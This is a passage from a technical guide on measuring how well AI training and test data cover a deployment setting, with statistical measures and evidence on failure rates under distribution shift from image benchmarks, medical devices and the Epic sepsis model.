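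Generated images might fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC's report accepts test data from simulation in some cases, but Reis and colleagues rate both simulation and generative AI as poor at covering rare events, because both depend on real data as a reference. Drawing on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles, they also cite data ageing, reuse and bias as limits on a dataset's suitability. The developer's problem here is reuse, because fixed-scanner images that suited one hospital are now used in a product for another.

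### Comparing the shares

The simplest comparison is to subtract each of the hospital's shares from the developer's. Adding up the differences, ignoring the minus signs, and dividing by two gives the total variation distance. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) proposes this measure for judging whether the people in a survey resemble the population. In the X-ray example, the distance is 30%, so the developer would have to replace 300 of the 1,000 test images to match the hospital's mix.

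Banks have long used another measure, the population stability index, to check whether new loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. With d for a stratum's share of the developer's data and u for its share in use, the formula is:

PSI = Σ (u − d) × ln(u / d)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each stratum adds a positive amount when the shares differ, and a large ratio adds more than a small one.

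| Stratum | Developer's data | Expected in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, fixed scanner | 80% | 50% | 0.141 |
| Adults, portable scanner on a ward | 15% | 30% | 0.104 |
| Adults, portable scanner in intensive care | 4.5% | 15% | 0.126 |
| Children, any scanner | 0.5% | 5% | 0.104 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.475 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 is a reason for alarm. The X-ray data have an index of 0.475, well above 0.25. The training data have the same mix as the test data, so the result applies to both.

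The index does not measure whether the model will fail more often, because its formula does not include miss rates. If the model missed 2% of collapsed lungs in every stratum, it would miss 2% at this hospital too, and the index would still be 0.475. Children and adults on the wards contribute equally to the total, although the model missed 20% of the children's cases and 6% of the adults'.

The index can even rise while the failure rate falls. Suppose a second hospital draws 98% of its cases from adults on a fixed scanner, 1% from portable scanners on the wards, and 0.5% each from intensive care and children. Its index would be about 0.50. But the model does best on adults on a fixed scanner, so if its miss rate in each stratum stayed the same, it would miss about 2.2% of the hospital's cases, compared with 3.5% in the developer's test. A high index is a reason to examine each stratum separately,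 and someone who does that first may not need the index.

The index also depends on the choice of strata. If the developer had recorded only whether each patient was an adult or a child, it would be about 0.11, which few people would worry about. If a stratum is empty, the formula divides by zero. Analysts usually substitute a tiny share, and the result depends on the share they choose. If the developer had tested no children, assuming a share of one in a thousand would make children's contribution to the index about 0.19, while one in a million would make it 0.54.

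#### Other ways to score the same mismatch

Stefani and colleagues use two related measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ u × ln(u / d), and the stability index is the sum of this divergence calculated in both directions. Cramér's V, in the form they give, is the square root of Σ (d − u)² / u. They propose bands for interpreting each measure, which they describe as guidance, not regulatory limits.

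Their formulas give the X-ray example a divergence of about 0.27, which is in the "moderate" band, and a V of about 0.61, which is a "fail", although both are calculated from the same four pairs of shares. The AI Act leaves the measure and the limit open, so it makes sense to fix both beforehand. Otherwise, a developer could pick the measure with the more favourable result.

Europe's aviation regulator suggests the chi-squared test, among others, for this. The test calculates how surprising the observed counts would be if the data followed the expected shares. Stefani and colleagues found it unusable on their 1.97 million rows, because with so much data even a negligible difference is statistically significant. For example, suppose a dataset should contain equal numbers of men and women but is 51% male. With 100 people, the test statistic is 0.04, far below the usual threshold for significance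 of 3.84, but with a million people and the same split, it is 400.

Their aircraft data also show that a dataset can cover a range well without matching the expected mix. The simulated encounters spanned 93% of the permitted height differences, and about 90% of the 100 intervals contained at least one example. But the divergence was 1.04, more than twice the limit for a "fail", because most encounters had a height difference of less than 500 feet. However, the researchers had assumed the expected distribution for their demonstration, and the data came from simulated near-collisions, where small height differences are likely. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from the assumption.

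#### What the data quality standard measures

ISO/IEC 5259-2 is a standard for measuring data quality in machine learning. Its European edition, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), has separate clauses on balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity. A draft of that edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made", which for the X-ray model would be the hospital's patients.

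*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the standard's measures software could calculate. It lists only one measure of representativeness, the "representativeness ratio", and concludes that this measure needs expert judgement and cannot be automated. Several measures of balance, such as the brightness and resolution of images, can be calculated from the dataset alone. A developer could therefore get good scores from a tool and still not know whether the data resemble any particular hospital. One of the standard's consistency measures does compare the distribution of values with a reference, and it can be automated once somebody supplies that reference.

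### Combinations of conditions

Comparing the data with the operating environment one condition at a time can miss a mismatch in how conditions combine. *The Global Representativeness Index* makes this point about surveys, where filling a quota for each group does not ensure that the combinations match the population. For example, a survey could have the right number of women and the right number of pensioners but no female pensioners.

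In an experiment, Jung and colleagues took a table of hospital data and replaced half the values in each of 14 text columns with other values from the same column. A measure that compares each column's distribution with that of clean data dropped by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one that checks whether the values in a row fit together dropped by 0.89.

Comparing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a project to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, which could do so for only one attribute at a time because the combinations had too few pictures. Combinatorial coverage is a compromise. Researchers at NIST developed much of this approach for ordinary software, after finding that most failures there depended on one setting or on a few settings together. The measure counts small combinations, usually pairs:

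coverage = combinations that appear in the data / combinations that could occur

If four conditions can each take three values, there are 81 full combinations but only 54 pairs of values from different conditions, and nine well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair. For machine learning, NIST researchers also compare two datasets by counting the combinations that occur in use but are missing from the training data.

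In the X-ray example, the five children are in the stratum "any scanner". If all five were imaged on the fixed scanner, the pair "child, portable scanner" has no test images, and this gap would not appear in the table of strata.

This measure counts a pair of conditions as covered whether the data contain one image of it or a thousand. A dataset of nine cases could therefore score 100%, even though nine cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The measure also ignores how often each pair occurs and misses problems that arise only when three conditions are present at once. Stefani and colleagues treat it as a separate check after comparing the proportions, because any data added to correct the proportions would also change the combinations.

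### Looking for conditions nobody listed

All the measures so far depend on somebody having thought of the right conditions. An assessor can look for conditions nobody thought of by training a second model, called a classifier, to tell old data from new. The assessor mixes 1,000 of the developer's X-rays with 1,000 of the hospital's, trains the classifier on half of the images and tests it on the rest. The training requires only the source of each image, not a diagnosis. If the classifier gets about 50% right, which is no better than guessing, it can't tell the two sets apart.

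For the X-ray model, the baseline for the classifier's accuracy is 65% rather than 50%, because the assessor already knows that the mix of strata differs between the developer's images and the hospital's. A classifier given only the stratum could guess "developer" for every adult on a fixed scanner and "hospital" for everyone else. It would be right for 80% of the developer's images and 50% of the hospital's, or 65% overall. If the real classifier gets 90% right, the images must also differ in some other way.

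A difference that the classifier detects may not matter. For example, the hospital might print its name in the corner of each image. The assessor can cover the corner, repeat the test and see whether the classifier's accuracy falls. An accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the data match either, because a weak classifier or a small sample can miss real differences. The classifier also can't detect concept drift, where the same input now calls for a different answer, because it isn't given the right answers.

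If the two sets are equally large, the classifier's output also roughly shows which images are underrepresented. If it gives an image a probability p of coming from the hospital, images like that are about p / (1 − p) times as common at the hospital as in the developer's data. A probability of 0.75 therefore means about three times as common. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

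#### How far a case is from the training data

Chemists have a related problem when they predict whether a substance is toxic from its molecular structure. Their models tend to work for molecules similar to those in the training data, so they define an "applicability domain" and treat predictions outside it with suspicion. People who map soil or vegetation from satellite images do much the same for regions where nobody has taken samples. One version used in mapping is:

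dissimilarity = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases

The distance is calculated from measured properties, with more weight on those that matter most to the model. An analyst then sets a limit, often based on the dissimilarities within the training data. Unlike the stability index, this method gives a result for each case, so a hospital could use it to send unusual images straight to a radiologist.

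The measure's reliability depends on how distance is defined. An X-ray with a chest drain may be almost identical, pixel by pixel, to one without, yet the model may fail on it. An image can also be far from everything in the training data and still be easy to interpret. When distance is calculated from thousands of properties, all the distances tend to become similar, which makes the limit less meaningful.

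In their review of earlier work, Stefani and colleagues describe other problems with drawing a boundary around the training data. One such boundary is the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the data. Adding data inside the hull leaves the score unchanged, even if the new data fill a hole in the middle. Drawing a sphere around each data point instead can overestimate coverage, and even give a result above 100%.

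### Estimating how much has not appeared yet

A list of conditions is never complete, but it is possible to estimate how often something new will turn up. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If f₁ is the number of combinations that appear exactly once among n cases, then:

share of future cases with an unseen combination ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose the hospital logs 1,000 consecutive cases of collapsed lung, which would take about six months. For each case, it records the scanner, the ward, the patient's age group and position, and any tubes or drains. If 60 cases have a combination of these details that appears only once in the log, then about 6% of future cases will have a combination that isn't in the log.

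If we take one case out of the log and treat it as the next patient, its combination is new to the other 999 cases only if it appears once in the whole log. This is true of 60 of the 1,000 cases, which gives an estimate of 6%. With a log of this size, that estimate could easily be off by a couple of percentage points.

At 2,000 cases a year, 6% would be about 120 patients. The formula doesn't show what their combinations are or whether the model can handle them. It assumes that cases are independent and that future patients come from the same mix, so it wouldn't account for a new scanner. It also needs a log of real use, since a test set built by adding one example of every oddity would have a large f₁ just because of how it was built.

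#### The claim that 95% of use is a blind spot

Having seen a combination once is not much to go on. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to combinations that appear fewer than τ times, where τ is a number that the assessor chooses. Their "blind-spot mass" is the total share of real use that falls into such combinations:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every x that appears fewer than τ times in the data

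They report that with τ set at 5, about 95% of use was a blind spot in two quite different datasets. One came from wrist sensors that recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs, the other from 275 hospital admissions. They take the similar results as a sign that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The hospital result depends heavily on sample size. The researchers sorted the 275 admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and a diagnosis counted as covered only if it appeared at least five times, or in 1.8% of admissions. A blind-spot mass of 94.9% means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared four times or fewer. The remaining 14 admissions had at most two different diagnoses between them. With ten times as many admissions, a diagnosis that accounts for 1%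 of them would appear about 27 times and no longer be in the blind spot.

The wrist-sensor result depends on how finely the researchers divided the data. They had 1,674 recordings of 12 activities. They print counts for five of the activities, each with at least 122 recordings, so none of these five would be a blind spot at τ = 5. The 95% figure comes from splitting activities further by sensor tilt and movement intensity, at a higher resolution than in most of their analysis. In a public dataset, similar splitting increased the number of combinations from 14 to 44 and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. With enough splitting it would reach 100%, because no two recordings are identical. It therefore means little that two datasets, divided in unrelated ways, both came out at 95%.

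Although the paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing estimate, its figures use the plain frequencies in the data as P(x). This gives combinations that never appeared a probability of zero, so the blind-spot mass for τ = 1 would always be zero. The shortcut doesn't explain the high figures, because a Good–Turing estimate would include cases whose combination appears up to five times, instead of up to four, and would therefore be the same or slightly higher.

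A bigger problem is that the frequencies of activities in the data don't match those in real use. Forward and backward falls each make up 7.3% of the wrist recordings, far more than in daily life. The data came from a controlled collection of activities, so we can't use them to estimate what share of real use is a blind spot. In the public dataset, neighbouring recordings also overlap by half, so they aren't independent.

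Even a correct figure of 95% would not be a failure rate. Pal and colleagues derive what they call an accuracy ceiling from this formula:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy where data are plentiful + B × accuracy where they are scarce

This is true of any model, but it limits the total only if accuracy in the blind spot is low. A model may do well on a rare combination because that combination resembles common ones. If the hospital keeps the same conditions and the same τ, the method still seems useful for checking whether a new batch of data shrinks the blind spot and which combinations contribute most to what is left.

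### General-purpose models

Nearly everything above assumes that someone can inspect the developer's data. Most developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, don't disclose their training data in any detail, and the collections are so large that a full list would be of little help. The EU AI Act requires providers of these models to publish a summary of the training content, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. An assessor might learn from the summary which kinds of sources the developer used, but probably not whether the data included enough documents of a specific type, such as discharge letters from Portuguese emergency departments.

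The uses of a general-purpose chatbot are open-ended too, so nobody can define its full operating environment or calculate what share of it the data cover.

Test results are also less reliable because the test questions may have been in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose a public test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them were in the model's training data with their answers. The model gets all 200 right, along with 80% of the other 800. Its score is then 84%, so its measured failure rate is 16%, but it would fail on 20% of new questions of the same kind. ISO/IEC's report recommends keeping training and test data independent, if necessary by giving the testing to a separate team. An outside assessor can't enforce that for data a developer collected from the internet years ago.

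The assessor can describe one use of the model instead of asking about the model in general. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers who use a language model to select applicants. They include whether the test data contain realistic applicants and types of job, reflect the region's language and educational qualifications, and are complete enough to reproduce the actual task, such as screening or ranking. An employer can answer these without knowing anything about the training data. The questions set no numerical limits, so the employer still has to decide what counts as enough.

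Once people are using the model, even in a small trial, the log of their requests can provide the missing description of the operating environment. LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells evaluation software, compares how densely these requests cluster with how densely the test questions do. In its example, customers often complain that they were charged twice in one billing cycle, but the density of similar questions in the dataset is only 0.31 times as high. The company concludes that the model is likely to do worse on these requests, which would be reasonable if the model had learned from this dataset. If the dataset was only used for testing, the low ratio means that the model has barely been tested on such requests, and a large language model may still handle them well.

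Good–Turing estimation uses the same log. If an employer sorts 500 applications by language, type of job and format, and 50 are each the only one of their kind, about one in ten future applications will be of a kind not seen in the trial. The employer can then extend the trial or send unfamiliar applications to a person.

To deal with contamination, the assessor can write new test questions based on the log, keep them private, and compare the model's score on them with its score on a public test of the same skills. A much better score on the public test suggests that the model has seen those questions before, although the new ones may be harder. One way to check is to have people answer both sets. The assessor should also replace the private questions from time to time, since testing a model through its developer's service means sending the questions to the developer.

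## How much failure rates rise when the data do not match

Coverage measures show which kinds of patient are scarce in the X-ray model's data. To estimate the likelihood of failure, the hospital also needs to know how many more collapsed lungs the model will miss as a result. Researchers have studied this by testing the same models on familiar and unfamiliar data, and by following products that hospitals already use. Most models do worse on unfamiliar data, but the size of the drop varies too much to predict from a coverage score.

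### New test sets from the same source

Even a small mismatch can raise the failure rate a lot. For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each. They took photographs from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested a wide range of existing models on the new sets.

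Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For a risk assessment, it helps to convert accuracy into a failure rate by subtracting it from 100%.

| Model | Failure rate, original test | Failure rate, new test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| Older method without a neural network, CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
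| Best model on ImageNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| AlexNet (an early neural network), ImageNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |

The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, which sounds reassuring, but its failure rate nearly tripled.

Chance can't explain the drops, because accuracy measured on 10,000 new ImageNet photographs should be within about one point of the true figure. Developers had spent years tuning their models to do well on the original test sets, but that doesn't seem to explain the drops either. If it did, the newest models should have gained little on the new photographs, yet each extra point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one.

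Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet test, the models got almost exactly their original scores. Selection could make an X-ray test easier too. If a developer discards every image on which its radiologists disagreed, the labels are cleaner, but the test leaves out difficult images that the model would still have to read in a hospital.

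### Predicting new accuracy from old accuracy

Every model did worse, but their ranking barely changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this pattern holds more widely, using more than 3,000 trained models and adding satellite images and wildlife photographs. For many pairs of datasets, a model's accuracy on the old data predicted its accuracy on the new data very well. Between ImageNet and its rebuilt test set, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it accounted for 88% among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the others.

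The line is straightest after a transformation called the probit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%. For a simplified type of data, Miller and colleagues derive this relation:

probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(old accuracy)

Here α is how much of the useful signal survives the change in conditions, and γ is how much the noise grows. In a simulation with α set to 0.7 and γ set to 1, a failure rate of 20% on the old data becomes 28% on the new data, 5% becomes about 12.5%, and 1% becomes about 5%. The same change therefore multiplies failures by 1.4 for a model that started at 20%, and by about five for one that started at 1%. This matches the pattern in the table, where the models with the lowest failure rates had the largest ratios.

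More training data of the same kind improved accuracy on both the old and new data, but did not change the line relating the two. If the X-ray developer added 10,000 more images from fixed scanners, the model would probably get better on images from both fixed and portable scanners, but its accuracy on portable ones would still be close to what the line predicts.

An assessor can rarely use the line directly. Drawing it requires testing several models on labelled data from the new setting, and a hospital considering one product does not have those results. The assessor can't use a line from another setting either, because the slopes differ. On the ordinary percentage scale, the slope was 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

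Older theory gives a valid limit that does not require a line, but the limit is too loose for planning. The two accuracies can differ by at most the distance between the two sets of data, measured for instance by the total variation distance. For the invented X-ray model that distance was 30%, so its miss rate of 3.5% could rise to as much as 33.5%. The true limit is probably higher, since the four strata ignore most of the ways X-rays differ.

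#### Where the line disappears

The exception closest to the X-ray example is a set of tissue slides from breast cancer patients, on which models look for tumours. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The new hospital differed mainly in how it stained and scanned the tissue. Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, and the wide spread remained. (Why models that test alike can fail so differently is a question about the models themselves, and the next section takes it up.)

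Models with higher accuracy on the old data can even do worse on the new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant details in the data can be enough to cause this. This matters for medical images because developers often use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports, and the software makes mistakes. A hospital that chose between products by published accuracy alone could then end up with the one that does worse on its patients.

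### Ten datasets with large drops

*WILDS* (2020) brings together ten datasets in which the conditions change in a realistic way, such as a new hospital, country or group of users. These are five of them, again converted into failure rates:

| Task | Comparison | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue | Known hospitals, then a new one | 6.8% | 29.7% |
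| Detecting toxic comments | Average, then the worst-served demographic group | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Rating product reviews | Average, then new reviewers for whom the model does badly | 28.1% | 46.2% |
| Identifying land use from satellites | Worst region, with and without training data from later years | 51.4% | 67.7% |
| Completing computer code | Known projects, then new ones | 24.6% | 32.1% |

The table is better evidence of how bad a mismatch can be than of how bad it usually is, so its figures would make poor base rates. The researchers selected the datasets because models did much worse on them. They also tried several other changes, including later reviews and different product categories, but left them out of the benchmark because many of the drops were modest.

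The new data may also be harder for any model, even one trained on similar data. In some regions, wheat grows so densely that it is difficult to tell one head from the next. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, *WILDS* added some data from the new regions to the training set and tested again on the same regions. Accuracy in finding wheat heads rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, so unfamiliarity had caused much of the problem. The X-ray developer could run a similar test by training the model on many more intensive care images. If it still missed nearly 20% of collapsed lungs in intensive care, the images themselves would probably be harder to read.

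Changes can also compound. In the satellite data, the accuracy gap between regions appeared only when the researchers tested on later years, so an assessor who checked regions and years separately could have missed it.

The researchers also tried three training methods meant to help models cope with changed conditions. On nine of the ten datasets, the methods generally did no better than ordinary training. For toxic comments, one of them raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70%, well short of the 92% average. Methods have developed since then, but a developer's statement that it used "robust training" justifies lowering the estimated likelihood of failure only if test results support it.

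### The Epic sepsis model

Many models in hospitals and banks use tables of data instead of images. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), researchers had paid little attention to changed conditions in such data, even though credit scoring and medical diagnosis use it. The best-known case in practice is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

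Studies of this model mostly report the area under the curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Epic, a health records company, reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for almost one in five of all hospitalized patients.

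New patients only partly explain this result, because Epic and the University of Michigan team also defined success differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong.

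Changing the definition of the outcome can by itself have a large effect on a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. With the same patients and the same scores, they got an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

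*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used the same definition of sepsis at four US health systems, covering 227,091 visits. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. Each health system had tuned the new version on its own past patients. The study didn't test the new version without tuning, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from a better model.

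The AUROC alone does not give the miss rate, which also depends on the score at which the software raises an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have needed to set this threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than that hospital does, even if the model ranked patients equally well at both.

The new version did worse at the two health systems that consisted of a single large specialist centre. Wong and colleagues suggest that these centres' patients were more complex, and that sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. An assessor could have guessed from the patient mix that performance would be worse there, but could hardly have guessed by how much.

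### What reviews of medical models found

Estimating a base rate requires data on more than one product. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that tested algorithms both on data like those they were developed on and on data from elsewhere. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data, including 42 (49%) whose performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 21 (24%) whose performance fell by at least 0.10.

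Even if outside data made no difference, about half the algorithms would appear to do worse on it by chance, so the finding that 81% did worse is weaker evidence than it seems. The larger losses are more informative, although the outside datasets were typically smaller, which makes large swings in either direction more likely.

Yu and colleagues also looked for study features associated with a larger loss in performance and found none. This may be the most important result for an assessor, because nothing they recorded about a study would have helped predict how far performance would fall. However, they could have missed a real pattern because their sample mixed many diseases, types of scan and measures of performance.

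Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covered studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, but individual results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%.

*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reviews models for diagnosing lupus, an autoimmune disease. On average, the models missed 8% of cases in studies that used only internal data and 10% in studies that used outside data. These were different studies of different models, so the difference doesn't measure how much any model got worse. The 10% average is also a poor guide to what another outside study would find, since the review estimates that its miss rate would probably fall between 1% and 68%.

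None of these reviews covers a random sample of products. Developers may be reluctant to publish an outside test that went badly, which would make the losses look too small. The *WILDS* datasets have the opposite bias, which makes losses look too large. If the invented hospital knew nothing else about its X-ray model, it could reasonably expect some loss of performance and treat a loss of 0.10 or more as a serious possibility, with a chance of perhaps one in four. The scale of these losses depends on the study, so a loss of 0.10 doesn't necessarily mean that the miss rate rises by ten points.

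### Missing validation and recalls

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for AI devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. They matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors.

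The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from companies listed on the stock market, a larger difference than the one associated with testing. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products early. Another possible explanation is that listed companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. The study doesn't show which is right.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed 903 devices from the same FDA list, so their study is not independent confirmation. The raw figures point the same way:

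| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The difference shrank after adjusting for other features. Devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a reported study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The statistical method is designed to pull weak associations towards zero, which probably explains some of the change. Recalls were more strongly associated with hardware, as products combining software with a physical device had a recall rate 4.45 times that of software alone.

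A recall is also a poor stand-in for a failure. It happens when someone notices a problem and the manufacturer acts, so a model that misses cases in a hospital that never checks for them may never be recalled. Some recalls in Lee and colleagues' study concerned physical or biochemical hazards unrelated to training data. Neither study measured how well a device's data matched its patients.

A clinical study doesn't settle that question either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found 13 recalled devices with a reported clinical study, and only two of those studies gave information by age group. An assessor can reasonably ask for more evidence when validation is missing, but would not be justified in multiplying the failure rate by 2.8.

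### Whether the pattern holds for language models

Models also did worse under changed conditions on the *WILDS* tasks that involve text or code. But those models were far smaller than today's chatbots, and researchers had trained each one for a single task. Current language models have learned from a wide range of text, so a new customer's way of writing is more likely to be familiar to them.

The closest parallel in the older experiments is pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset. Miller and colleagues took models pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on each task. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, pretraining improved accuracy, but the models lost as much accuracy under changed conditions as models without pretraining that had scored equally well under the original conditions. On wildlife photographs, the pretrained models showed a different relationship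 between accuracy under the original conditions and accuracy under changed ones. When the researchers applied ImageNet models to the CIFAR-10 tests without further training, the gap in accuracy between the old and new tests narrowed but did not close.

They suspect that general data help when they include the variation found in the new setting. ImageNet has photographs from many angles, which could help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellites, which always look straight down. If the same is true of text, broad training would protect a chatbot against some changes and not others, and we couldn't tell which from the amount of training data alone. The ratios in the tables above are therefore a poor guide to a current language model, and could be too high or too low.

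A company can measure the effect for its own use with three sets of questions. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of a public benchmark, 10% of new questions written to the same instructions, and 18% of real customer requests of the same general type. The first increase could come from contamination or, as with ImageNet, from slightly harder questions. The second reflects the difference between test questions and what customers ask. Someone who compared only the first and last figures might attribute all 13 points to that difference, which accounts for only 8.

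### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Labelling data often costs more than collecting it. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays, but a radiologist would need to study each one again to establish whether the model was right. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data.

One method uses the model's confidence scores to estimate the failure rate. Suppose the X-ray model gives the right answer on 95% of the developer's images, with and without a collapsed lung. The developer finds the score that 5% of these images fall below, say 0.80. The hospital then runs the model on its own images, and 9% fall below 0.80, so the estimated failure rate is 9%. This relies on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If it misses collapsed lungs in patients with chest drains at a confidence of 0.97, those failures are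 not counted.

The 9% also mixes missed cases with false alarms. Only a small share of X-rays show a collapsed lung, so the model could miss half of these cases without changing the overall figure much. The hospital cannot estimate the miss rate because it does not know which images show a collapsed lung.

Another approach compares models with each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) builds on the finding that accuracy on old and new data often follows a line. The share of cases on which two neural networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. An assessor would proceed as follows:

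1. Run several models on the old and the new data, and record how often each pair agrees.
2. Draw a line through the results. Suppose that pairs which agree on 90% of the old data agree on 80% of the new, and pairs which agree on 96% of the old agree on 89% of the new.
3. Apply the line to a model whose accuracy on the old data is known. With these figures, an accuracy of 94% becomes 86%, so the failure rate rises from 6% to 14%.

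The published method uses the probit scale, but the steps are the same. It needs several models for the same task, which a hospital with one closed product doesn't have. It also works only if accuracy follows a line, which it didn't on the tissue slides. If the points for agreement are scattered, the assessor shouldn't use the result. Even a neat line can mislead if all the models learned the same mistake from similar data, because they will agree on wrong answers.

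Like the classifier that compares old and new images, these methods can't detect concept drift. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the patients' records and the model's scores were identical under all three definitions of sepsis. A method that used only those records and scores would give the same estimate for all three, although the model's true performance differed. A sharp rise in a label-free estimate of the failure rate is a good reason to pay for labels, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

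### Differences that coverage scores miss

*WILDS* reports a case of poor performance despite good coverage. Models were trained on records of New York police stops to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon had one. They did worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops and whom a coverage score would therefore have rated as the safest part of the data. Training separate models on the worst-served groups didn't reduce the gap. The researchers suspect that the records for these groups were less reliable, possibly because of biased policing.

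The link between inputs and the right answer can also differ from place to place, even when the inputs look ordinary. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical measurements had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that difference may reflect patient numbers, since associations are easier to detect in larger groups. But in certain departments, some measurements that doctors routinely use to identify sepsis did not distinguish patients who had it from those who didn't. Scores based on fixed rules did worse in those departments, while machine learning models were less affected.

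In the X-ray example, the model would miss about as many collapsed lungs in adults on the fixed scanner as in children, even though children are the obvious gap in the test data. Children supplied five of the 1,000 test images, and the measured miss rate for them was 20%. The hospital expects about 100 collapsed lungs in children a year, so the model would miss about 20. Adults on the fixed scanner supplied 800 test images and had a miss rate of 2%, but the hospital expects 1,000 such cases a year, so the model would also miss about 20 of those.

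Suppose the hospital's fixed scanner processes images differently from the developer's, and this triples the miss rate to 6%, about the same increase as for the best CIFAR-10 model. The model would miss 40 more adults a year, which is twice the number of children it misses. The table of strata would not change, because it records only that the scanner is fixed. To detect the increase, the hospital would need radiologists to label some of its own fixed-scanner X-rays, including some from the group that seemed to need checking least.

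## How to weigh model complexity and unexplained failures

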